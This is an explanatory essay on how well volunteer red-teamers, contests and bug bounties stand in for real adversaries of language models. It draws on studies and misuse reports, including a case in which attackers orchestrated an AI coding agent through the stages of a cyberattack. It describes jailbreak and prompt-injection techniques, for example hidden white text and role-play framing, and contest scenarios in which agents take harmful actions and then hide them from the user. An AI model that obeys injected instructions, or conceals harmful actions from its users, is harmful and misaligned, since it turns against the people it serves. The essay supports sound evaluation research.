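# How well benign volunteer testers stand in for real adversaries of language models

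## What are volunteer testers supposed to tell us about real adversaries?

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it to find where it fails. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, red-team their own models, and so do governments that want to check the companies' work. Volunteer testers, who attack a model with permission and without wishing to cause harm, do much of this work. The term "volunteer" here includes people who work for a fee per task or for prizes, as well as those who work for nothing. Real adversaries are people and organisations that use or attack a model to do something harmful or forbidden in the world, for example a fraudster who wants convincing emails. Developers and officials commonly treat the volunteers' results as a sign of how a model will fare against adversaries, but this is justified only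 as far as the two groups attack in similar ways.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and safeguards

Suppose a bakery chain puts a chat assistant on its website and instructs it never to give out the recipe for its lemon cake. When a customer asks for the recipe outright, the assistant politely refuses. Another customer asks for a bedtime story in which a grandmother bakes the cake, and the assistant writes one that includes all the quantities. The request for the story is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse.

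A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material a model reads, which turn the model against its user or operator. The attacker does not need to talk to the model. Suppose the bakery's assistant also reads suppliers' price lists and places orders. Someone could add a line of white text on a white background to one of the lists, telling any assistant that reads it to order forty extra crates of lemons. The employee who asked for a price comparison would never see the line. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a web browser.

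A safeguard is anything that prevents misuse, such as the assistant's refusal. The bakery could also add an input filter that blocks messages about the cake, an output filter that checks replies for the quantities before they go out, and an account check that suspends a customer after ten suspicious requests. Such measures have gaps. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator, gives the example of deliberate misspellings that slip past a content filter. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from a group that publishes shared tests for AI systems, therefore separates how safely a system answers ordinary or plainly harmful questions from how well its safeguards hold up when someone tries to get round them. Two systems with similar scores for ordinary safety can differ a good deal under attack.

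Red teams usually summarize an exercise by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. If testers send the bakery's assistant 200 messages, and a pastry chef judging the replies finds the recipe in 14 of them, the rate is 7 percent. A more lenient chef who also accepts a bare list of ingredients might get 12 percent from the same replies.

What counts as an attempt can matter even more. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates usually count the goals an attacker reached, sometimes after many tries, rather than individual tries. They examine one comparison in which a new attack scored 0.89 and an established one 0.31. The new attack had 392 tries per request, while the established one had only a single reply judged. A request that works one time in a hundred will work at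 least once in 392 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent.

### Forms of volunteer testing

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy's. In the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency had teams of evaluators act as attackers against classified computer systems, and during the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work.

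The red side in these exercises stood in for an enemy. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that emulating adversaries is the defining feature of red teaming, and that AI red teaming does not yet do it properly. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives their argument slight support, since it defines red teaming as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse and does not mention an adversary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some experts consider attacks that use only prompts closer to stress testing than to red teaming in the security sense.

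Crowdwork and public events are two of the four main forms of volunteer testing for language models. In crowdwork, the most routine form, a developer recruits people through an online platform and pays them to provoke a model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, paid 324 crowdworkers between $15 and $20 an hour and collected nearly 40,000 attacks over eight months, according to Ofcom. Public events, such as the one at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, let anyone who attends take part. According to *Reality Check* (2025), these events are meant to complement expert testers and widen the range of risks tested.

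Prize contests draw more motivated attackers. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran one with the UK AI Security Institute that offered $171,800 in prizes. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and about 62,000 of those attempts succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). Bug bounties pay outsiders for each weakness they report. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, gave bounty hunters a list of forbidden images to try to produce. Ofcom quotes a member of Snap's safety team who was surprised that many of the bounty hunters knew little about AI but still got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

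The term "red-teaming" covers very different exercises. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, including automated ones. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and participants ranged from lay people to licensed professionals.

### From the test to the adversary

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) states in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that contests between human attackers offer a better chance of finding out how well a model's defences would withstand "real-world adversaries". This reasoning is sensible, if incomplete, because a fixed list of old attacks becomes outdated, whereas volunteers, like real adversaries, adapt to the model they are attacking.

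A little notation shows what else the inference needs. Let *p(g, m, b)* be the chance that a model fails when someone attacks it with goal *g*, method *m* and attacker budget *b*, where the budget covers the attempts, time, money, accounts, skill and tools that the attacker can spend. Let *t(g, m, b)* be the share of testers' attacks that have that combination, and *a(g, m, b)* the share of adversaries' attacks that have it. Then

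measured failure rate = Σ *t(g, m, b)* · *p(g, m, b)*

real failure rate = Σ *a(g, m, b)* · *p(g, m, b)*

The model contributes the same *p* to both lines. The weights differ, and nothing about running a larger test brings *t* closer to *a*. (Even the real failure rate is only part of the risk, which also depends on how many adversaries there are and how much damage each success does.)

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three conditions for using a test to draw conclusions about deployment. The sample must be large enough, success on the test must carry over to inputs outside it, and the test inputs must represent those the model will receive in use. The weights concern this last condition. Kaur adds that a harm rate always depends on the procedure, the judge, the threat model (the attacker and the harm that the testers have in mind) and the sampling,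 as well as on the model.

Attack success rates can vary greatly with the attacks used. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for a DeepMind chatbot and counted the offensive replies. Half a million questions from the untrained question-writer drew offensive replies 3.7 percent of the time. After the researchers trained the question-writer to provoke such replies, the rate for the same chatbot passed 40 percent. In the Gray Swan contest, about 3.4 percent of all attempts worked. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, then used the contest's data to build a benchmark, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time against every agent they tested.

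Nobody observes the adversaries' weights directly. The evidence about these weights comes from misuse reports, in which providers publicly describe harmful use they detected and stopped, and from prompts that researchers collect in the wild.

### Coverage, rate and ranking

People who cite a volunteer test may have any of three claims in mind, and a test can support one without supporting the others. Coverage is the claim that testers find the same weaknesses adversaries would. Rate is the claim that the model fails about as often for adversaries as for testers. Ranking is the claim that if model A held up better than model B in the test, it will also hold up better against real adversaries.

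In this example, which uses invented numbers, three assistants, A, B and C, each guard a recipe for a different bakery. Casual attackers leave after a trick or two, while persistent ones keep trying for days. In the test, 90 percent of attackers are casual, compared with only 20 percent of the rival bakers who want the recipe.

| Assistant | Casual attackers who succeed | Persistent attackers who succeed | Failure rate in the test | Failure rate in reality |
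|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 24.4% |
| B | 6% | 60% | 11.4% | 49.2% |
| C | 1% | 70% | 7.9% | 56.2% |

The test ranks A and B correctly but gets their failure rates badly wrong. A is the safer of the two, but it fails five times as often in reality as in the test. B is worse than A against both casual and persistent attackers, so changing the mix of attackers can't reverse their order. C looks better than B in the test because it is very good at turning away casual attackers, but in reality it is the worst of the three. C becomes worse than B once persistent attackers make up more than a third of the total.

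Volunteer tests can also overestimate how often real attacks succeed. If a prize contest attracts the persistent attackers while most actual misusers give up quickly, every model will look weaker in the test than it is in use.

Such a table does not show coverage. A weakness that a volunteer finds certainly exists, but one that no volunteer found may be absent, rare, or outside what anybody tried. A test without failures is some evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. Kaur works through an example with 520 prompts and no failures. Someone who initially thought failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 equally likely should still give the higher rate a probability of about 43 percent after the test. If the two rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the probability of the higher rate would fall to about 7 percent.

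That calculation assumes that the prompts sample the right attacks. If they leave out a whole type of attack, more prompts of the same sort will not help. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that crowds working under time limits tended to return to whatever was easy to break, so harder areas may have gone untested. High success rates don't guarantee breadth either. When the question-writing model that Perez and colleagues trained reached a success rate above 40 percent, 78 percent of its questions contained the same word.

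Ranking is probably the most modest of the three claims, but it can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with attackers. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time. A judge who correctly judges 80 percent of each system's replies, but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, would report failure rates of 46 percent for one and 60 percent for the other. A test can also be too hard to rank systems, and a benchmark that every agent fails nearly every time comes close to that.

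CAISI relies mostly on coverage and ranking. In the contest it discusses, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack on each of 13 models. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and CAISI thinks this can help users judge the risks of models they might adopt. The ranking helps those users only if it also holds for the people who will attack them.

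### Goals, persistence and resources

To compare volunteer testers with real adversaries, we need a way to describe attackers. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Three characteristics are enough for this comparison.

Goals are what the attacker wants from the model. A tester may be content with any reply that breaks a rule, but the rival baker needs a recipe that works.

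Persistence is how many attempts an attacker makes, over how long, and whether the attacker comes back after being refused. It can matter even when the attacker has no skill. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to an older Meta model and repeated each one 50 times. At least one reply counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests. An earlier study, with a different judge and a single try per request, had reported 31 percent. An adversary might keep going for 20 exchanges, but one expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a weakness that appears only after about that many, because ordinary users do not behave that way.

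The rest of the attacker budget is resources, which include money, accounts, skill and tools. Feffer and colleagues (2024) list questions for anyone planning an exercise, including "Do these resources realistically mirror those of the adversary?"

Perez and colleagues described the problem early, in 2022, listing three advantages that outside adversaries have over a developer's own red team. First, an adversary needs only one successful attack, while defenders have to deal with every possible attack across an enormous space of inputs. Second, adversaries may pursue a kind of harm that the red team never considered; a hate speech classifier, for example, will not detect misinformation. Third, attacks often transfer between models, so an adversary who has broken other models already has attacks that may work on a new one.

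The paper opens with the case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but not for that one. In the later contest data that CAISI describes, attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to transfer to the weaker ones, but not the other way round.

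Perez and colleagues argued that a developer's own red team has some advantages over adversaries. It can query the model without limit, inspect its internals and training data, draw on knowledge of the system that outsiders lack, and find and fix failures before anyone else gets to try. Volunteers share only some of these advantages. The crowds that Feffer and colleagues studied in 2024 had limited time and reached the models only through an ordinary programming interface, without access to their internals. Volunteers can still have the advantage of going first, provided that the developer invites them before release and acts on what they find.

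## Who volunteers to attack models, and what shapes what they find?

Many of the first people to attack ChatGPT did so unasked. After OpenAI released it in late 2022, users posted many screenshots on Twitter and Reddit of the chatbot breaking its rules. They had no formal permission, but developers urgently needed testers and drew on the users' posts. Companies and governments have since recruited their own attackers, and their choices about recruitment, instructions and pay all affect what those attackers find.

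### Enthusiasts and crowdworkers

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of these early enthusiasts in December 2022 and January 2023. Twenty-four were men. The group included professors, an artist, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems at the owner's request) and a person who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Many named curiosity or play as a main motive, and some hoped to make the models safer. They had no settled name for their hobby. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, and others offered "alchemy" or "spellcasting".

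The researchers began with the people who posted most about jailbreaks in the busiest online forums, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. This works well for mapping a community, but it can't reach people who stay out of it. A fraudster with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep quiet about it, since publicity could lead the developer to fix the weakness. He wouldn't post in the forums, and the people who do may never have heard of him.

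Inie and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. They also include open sharing and the absence of malice in their definition of red teaming, so their conclusion that red teamers mean no harm is partly true by definition. Reputation mattered even to people who shared their work freely. One interviewee talked about "subjugating" AI agents, then asked the researchers not to attach his name to the remark.

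Enthusiasts and criminals may still use the same techniques. Inie and colleagues recall the computer worm that brought down the early internet in 1988, whose creator reportedly just wanted to see whether it could be done. The interviews are good evidence of why people attack models in public, but they provide almost no evidence of how many people attack them in private, or with what aims.

Anthropic recruited quite different people for the crowdwork exercise mentioned earlier, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). It hired 307 of the 324 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest through the freelancing site Upwork. The researchers asked workers to "make the AI behave badly" in conversation and suggested a few topics. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful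 one, which gave every attack two chances to succeed. Workers then rated their own success.

Like the interviews, this exercise is old, and its failure rates are a poor guide to current models, but the gaps in the attacks are still informative. Reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 attacks, and the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, dishonest or otherwise unethical behaviour, and bullying. In the whole set of 38,961 attacks, the researchers saw no attempts to get harmful computer code, although the models' training data included code.

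A few Anthropic employees also attacked the models informally and found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowd's nearly 39,000 attempts. One was asking the model to play a malevolent character. That requires no technical training, so lack of skill can't explain the omission.

### Two large contests

Participants in the two Gray Swan contests chose to compete at breaking models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* covers the spring 2025 contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the other. CAISI also used that second contest to compare models.

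| | Contest of spring 2025 | Contest reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About a month | Three weeks |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the 2025 contest, entrants attacked agents that had simulated tools, either by chatting with them directly or through prompt injection. The organisers released new scenarios each week. For example, an entrant might have to get another patient's records from a medical assistant with access to a hundred patients' records. Entrants saw the results of their attacks in real time. An automated judge gave the first verdict, which entrants could appeal to human experts.

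The second contest dealt only with prompt injection and added a secrecy requirement. In most scenarios the agent had to carry out a harmful action and then give the user a final reply with no sign that anything had gone wrong. Eighteen scenarios involved agents with tools for jobs such as shopping or healthcare, fifteen involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operate a computer through its screen.

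Entrants in this contest had a lot of help. They knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, including which tools the agent had already used, but not the tools' full definitions. They could try an attack, watch the agent's response and revise it as often as they liked before asking for a verdict. An outside attacker would first have to find out what the agent was doing, and might need details such as the identifier of a particular email.

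The organisers also removed some obstacles that an outsider would face. They asked companies to switch off any extra filters that normally came with their services. Because entrants had permission to attack the models, on a platform built for the purpose, they had no reason to fear losing their accounts over a burst of suspicious messages.

In other respects, the rules limited entrants. Each attack had to fit into one fixed place in one document or web page, and the agent then acted once. Entrants could start again with a new version but couldn't build up an attack over several exchanges with the same agent.

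The success rate that Dziemian and colleagues report is better read as that of their particular entrants under generous conditions. They describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, which seems too strong. Entrants had more information than most outsiders would, but a more skilled attacker with the same information might have succeeded more often. The measured rate also includes every clumsy first try.

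Contests do find weaknesses that fixed collections of attacks miss. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes another contest, with more than 500 participants, in which human attackers succeeded in every scenario and the fixed attacks succeeded in none. Gray Swan's team plans to repeat its prompt injection contest every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models.

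### The most productive attackers

The number of participants in a test can overstate how many people produced most of its results. About 50 of Anthropic's crowdworkers made roughly 80 percent of the attacks. In the contest reported in 2026, the 50 most active entrants made about 88 percent of attempts, an average of roughly 4,800 each, and accounted for about the same share of successes.

The attacks that worked most widely came from even fewer people. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that had succeeded in at least three scenarios. One entrant wrote every attack in the largest group, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other entrants each wrote one of the next three groups, and nine people wrote the fifth. Successes against two of the models rose sharply at about the time entrants discovered attacks of this kind.

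A contest's results can therefore depend on whether a particular person happens to enter. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 500 would come up with an attack that works this widely, and that entrants are a random draw from the population of possible attackers. A contest with 464 entrants would then have about a 40 percent chance (0.998⁴⁶⁴) of including no such person. Asking the same 464 people for more attempts would not change that chance, but with 2,000 entrants it would fall to about 2 percent.

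Concentration also makes success rates less certain than they look. Overall, 3.2 percent of the attempts in this contest succeeded. If all of the nearly 272,000 attempts were independent, the margin of error would be only about 0.07 percentage points either way. But one person's attempts resemble each other. The usual correction multiplies the margin by

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of attempts per person and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts by the same person. With *m* at 4,800 and *ρ* at only 0.01, the margin becomes about seven times as wide, or roughly half a percentage point. This is a rough calculation, since some entrants made far more attempts than others, but it shows how quickly a huge number of attempts can shrink to a modest amount of evidence.

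Rankings of models seem less affected. Most models in this contest faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and models with more attackers did not show clearly higher success rates. Ganguli and colleagues' main comparisons between models also still held after they adjusted for the most prolific and most effective workers. Neither check shows what a different group of attackers would have found, but they make it unlikely that a few prolific people produced the rankings by concentrating on certain models.

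### Experts and novices

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, give some reason to doubt that organisers should recruit only experts. They recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and asked them to rate their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. They classed the 46 who chose 5 or below as novices and the other 46 as experts. Everyone was asked to get GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write a believable fake news story. They could make as many attempts as they liked and stop whenever they wanted.

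Experts got detailed answers more often than novices and were more likely to succeed several times, while some novices never succeeded. Most novices (39 of 46) began by asking directly for the story, which never worked. Only 11 of the experts tried that.

But many novices also succeeded, and their successful attempts were more varied. Forty-one of the experts imitated jailbreaks already in circulation, sometimes down to the names of the fictional characters. Novices knew fewer of these, and some thought of presenting the request as a way to protect someone from harm, an approach the researchers had not seen in their collection of 448 jailbreaks from the internet. Everyone who tried it succeeded at least once.

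Yu and colleagues suggest that familiarity with existing jailbreaks may have narrowed the experts' thinking. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Participants judged their own expertise, almost two thirds were between 18 and 25, and the study tested only one harmful goal, on a model that is now very old. Success at getting a fake news story also doesn't show that a novice could recognise a correct answer to a dangerous technical question. Ganguli and colleagues similarly worried that crowdworkers who asked for instructions for making explosives or drugs might not be able to tell good instructions from bad ones.

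An organiser's choice between experts and a mixed group depends on what the test is supposed to show. Experts are more useful for checking whether a known family of attacks still works. A mixed group may cover more kinds of attack, since its members start from different ideas. Real adversaries probably also include both experts and non-experts, but the right mixture for estimating a real failure rate is unknown.

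### Instructions, scenarios and judges

Volunteers usually attack what organisers ask them to attack. In one scenario from the 2025 contest, entrants had to get a drug company's sales agent to sell at least 1,250 vials of insulin at $350 or more each, when the legal limit was $35. This is a clear test of whether the agent will break a rule, but few customers would probably want to pay ten times the legal price.

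The wording of testers' instructions can also affect what they find. Feffer and colleagues followed their 2026 review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods with an experiment on such instructions. They took five sets that organisers had written for human testers, including those from Anthropic's crowdwork and the 2025 contest. A language model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) and at three levels of detail, ranging from naming only the area to naming one specific harm.

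This produced 45 versions. The researchers gave each version to the same attacking model, which wrote 100 attacks per version and tried to refine them against five target models. Of the 22,500 simulated attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
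| Explicit definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |
| Description of the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |

The averages for broad and narrow descriptions hide differences between types of harm. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6 to 12.5 percent as the instructions became more specific, perhaps because naming a notorious danger makes a model more likely to refuse. For psychological harm, the narrowest instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7 percent.

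The researchers deliberately varied the area of harm and the level of detail, so the evidence for those effects is fairly strong. The evidence on length, examples and definitions is weaker because there were only five original sets of instructions, and the ones containing examples may have worked better for some other reason. All the attackers were models, so the experiment can't show that people would respond to the wording in the same way.

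Feffer and colleagues also compared how much the instructions and the target model affected success. A typical change of target model multiplied the odds of success by about 1.31, and a typical change in the area of harm by about 1.24. They conclude that the choice of subject matters almost as much as the choice of model. That may not hold for a wider range of models. Three of their five main targets came from one company, and success rates varied widely between models in the contest reported in 2026, from 0.5 percent for the most robust to 8.5 percent for the least.

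In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people attack a chatbot in 8,360 conversations. Each person received a particular combination of instructions rather than a general invitation to cause trouble. The instructions might specify the rule to break, how aggressive to be, the chatbot's supposed use and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target.

The researchers then took up to 4,000 conversations each from their own exercise, Anthropic's crowdwork and the DEF CON event, and sorted them by meaning into twenty clusters. They added ordinary conversations that users had flagged because the chatbot behaved badly. Anthropic's testers had concentrated on malicious requests, crime and explicit stories. The DEF CON conversations were often about passwords, personal data and how the model had been trained. In the new exercise, the largest clusters were about gender and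 race, in line with the instructions.

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions do not broaden coverage, because testers who choose their own subjects also cluster in a few areas. The paper is inconsistent about whether detailed instructions reduce this clustering or only move it to areas the organisers want tested. The second claim has better support. Organisers will probably learn very little about a subject that their detailed instructions leave out.

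None of the three exercises fully matched the flagged conversations. The cluster on software and image analysis contained 426 of the 3,165 flagged conversations, but only one conversation from Anthropic's crowdwork, 11 from DEF CON and none from the new exercise. This may be partly because testers in the new exercise could not upload documents. Many of the people who flagged conversations may also have been ordinary users annoyed by a bad answer rather than adversaries. The comparison therefore shows a gap between testing and everyday use, and the gap between testing and misuse could differ.

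Gaps like these can begin with the organisers' idea of risk. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate collections of test attacks. They concluded that these practitioners tended to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the needs of particular users. Even capable volunteers may never get to test a situation that the designers didn't think of.

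How a scenario is built also affects the success rate. In the 2025 contest, attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for direct attacks through chat, so an organiser could change the overall rate by changing the mix of the two. In the later contest, attacks on coding agents succeeded least often, at 2.5 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for agents with other tools. Dziemian and colleagues think this may be because they built the coding scenarios from records of real work, which look more like the material used in safety training. If so, artificial scenarios could make agents look more vulnerable than they are in real use.

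Finally, organisers choose the judges. In Anthropic's exercise, reviewers' agreement on which attacks had succeeded was only poor to fair. Weidinger and colleagues found that judges who belonged to the group under attack considered the hate speech rule broken in 50 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for other judges. The researchers also expected that people attacking their own group might imitate real abusers more closely, because they would know the usual insults and stereotypes. But those attackers were no more successful than others, and the study did not compare their attacks with real abuse.

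### Pay and prizes

Pay can attract skilled people and keep them working after the novelty has worn off, but the available evidence suggests that they adapt to whatever the organisers pay for. None of these studies randomly assigned people to different kinds of pay, so they don't directly test whether it makes volunteers more like real adversaries, many of whom also want to make money.

Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, so they earned more by finishing quickly. Some reused one simple request for an insult and changed only the target and the first letter, which produced many attacks but little information. Weidinger and colleagues paid for time instead, to remove any reason to rush. Their testers held longer conversations, averaging about 16 turns, but they also had instructions to aim for 10 to 15, so pay may not have been the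 cause.

Prizes create other incentives. The 2025 contest rewarded the total number of successful attacks, speed, and being first to break a target. Counting successes encourages entrants to look for one attack they can reuse across many models and scenarios. A prize for speed favours tricks they already know, while a prize for the first success gives them a reason to try targets nobody has beaten. A combination of prizes is therefore probably better than a single leaderboard, but all of them reward things organisers can count.

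A real adversary may care about none of these. Someone who wants to steal from one company needs only one attack that works on that company's system, and gains nothing from breaking twenty others. Someone who runs a large fraud may want an attack that works reliably for months, even if it took weeks to find. A contest that counts successes will tend to undervalue both kinds of attack.

Scoring can also give testers a goal unrelated to real-world harm. Inie and colleagues raise this concern about HackAPrompt, an earlier contest in which entrants almost always had to make a model produce one fixed phrase. A computer can check for the phrase instantly, which makes scoring easy and fair. But the phrase is useless outside the contest, and the tricks that produce it may not work for producing dangerous output.

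In 39 of the 41 scenarios in the contest reported in 2026, a program checked whether the agent had actually taken the harmful action, such as running a particular command. To succeed in these scenarios, entrants had to achieve something a criminal might want, even if they didn't share a criminal's motives. This is a better test than a crowdworker's rating, because a crowdworker who rates a conversation "very successful" may have obtained nothing of use.

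The sums were also small relative to the effort. The 2025 prizes come to less than 10 cents per attempt, and those in the later contest to about 15 cents. Entrants may have hoped for one of the larger prizes, but curiosity, competition and reputation probably mattered a great deal too, as they did for the enthusiasts of 2022. Participants in the fake news study received only a $15 gift card and many still succeeded, so money may matter little when the target is easy.

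Bug bounties usually pay only the first person to report a weakness, so submitting many copies of one attack brings no advantage. Organisers can restrict what people look for, as Snap did with its list of forbidden images. Bounty hunters have little reason to find out how long a weakness would stay useful or how much harm it could do, because they are paid for reporting it to the developer, whereas an adversary profits only by keeping it secret and using it.

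## What do misuse reports show, and how far can they serve as the yardstick?

Misuse reports are the most detailed public record of what real adversaries do with language models. A provider can read a fraudster's requests, which the victim almost never sees, and may notice an operation while it is still in preparation. But no provider sees all misuse, and each publishes only part of what it sees.

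### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

The most systematic misuse report so far is probably *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), in which Guru, Moix and Klein analysed 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers left out other accounts banned in the same period that lacked enough detail to classify.

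They wrote a summary of each account's activity and extracted the attacker's methods from it. They then matched these methods to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of tactics and techniques observed in computer attacks. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at some stage of an attack, such as avoiding detection, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The matching produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

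Accounts averaged 16.7 observations each, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so each observation seems to record that an account used a technique, not how often. The data would not distinguish someone who asked for one malicious program from someone who asked for fifty.

| What the account holder did | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Tried to evade defences in any way | 84.4% |
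| Misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 80% |
| Developed capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguised files or code | 64.7% |
| Collected data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabled or weakened security software | 54.9% |
| Moved from one computer to others in a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. Far fewer used it for work inside a victim's network, such as moving between computers (lateral movement). Four tactics from the later stages of an attack, including lateral movement and the removal of stolen data, made up only 8.7 percent of all observations. The balance shifted slightly between the first and second halves of the year, as searches for user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent and phishing fell by 8.6 percent.

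These figures cover only the parts of an attack for which the attacker used Claude. A person who got malware from Claude and then broke into a company by hand would appear in the data only as a malware developer.

### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depend on the attacker: how clear the harmful intent is, how skilled the person seems (graded by Claude from the account's prompts and tool use), whether other intelligence points to a known threat, and what the person does to avoid detection. Up to 35 more depend on how much the model could help with the requested harm and how risky the interface is. Coding agents and direct programming access score highest for interface risk because they allow automation. The last 30 points are for actual or potential consequences, as judged by the company's classifiers and investigators.

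Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors, and as Guru and colleagues explain, the whole score is then zero if any factor is zero. An attacker with obvious intent who builds working malware but has no known victim might score 30, 25 and 0. Those scores multiply to zero but add up to 55, and a defender would want to know about this person. The drawback of adding is that the total measures how much attention a case deserves and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

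The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. The researchers take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous work, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Another possible explanation is that the risk score depends partly on what the model can do, so a better model could raise scores even if attackers kept asking for the same things.

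Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but the rise from 33 to 56 percent only shows a change in the make-up of a selected sample, and the percentage could rise even if the total number of attackers fell.

### Skill, breadth and orchestration

Security teams have traditionally judged attackers by their skill and by how many techniques they use. Neither predicted the risk score well. Skill was itself part of the score, so the researchers removed it before comparing the two, and found a correlation of only 0.28. The correlation between the number of techniques and risk was 0.27. Each measure therefore accounts for less than 8 percent of the variation in risk (the correlation squared).

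Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The company attributes the small gap to a model's ability to do highly technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. The stage of the attack was a better guide than the number of techniques. The 54 account holders who used Claude for lateral movement averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

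Among everyone who tries to misuse a model, skill may matter more than its weak correlation with risk scores suggests, because the sample includes only people who got far enough to leave a detailed trace. If 1,000 novices and 100 experts tried to mount an attack with a model's help, and 2 percent of the novices and 40 percent of the experts got that far, the sample would contain 20 novices and 40 experts. All 60 might have similar risk scores, so skill would seem irrelevant, even though the experts were twenty times as likely to enter the sample.

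The best argument against measuring risk by the number of techniques used comes from an espionage operation that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The operation received the maximum score of 100 and used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had used at least as many, and several low-risk accounts had used more. Its orchestration was unusual. The attackers built software around Claude Code that let the model carry out one stage of the attack after another and decide what to examine next. People set the overall direction and controlled the final removal of data.

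ATT&CK has entries for the individual steps in such an operation, but none for a model that links the steps together, changes course during an attack or acts without a person's approval. Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE, which maintains the catalogue. Until those entries exist, an organiser could find every ATT&CK technique represented in volunteers' attacks and still not have tested anything like the most dangerous operation in the study.

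### Attackers in the other reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers a wider range of people and harms. The cases date from December 2025 to August 2026 and include hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (using one model's output to train another). The actors include criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions, politically motivated individuals and suspected state-sponsored groups.

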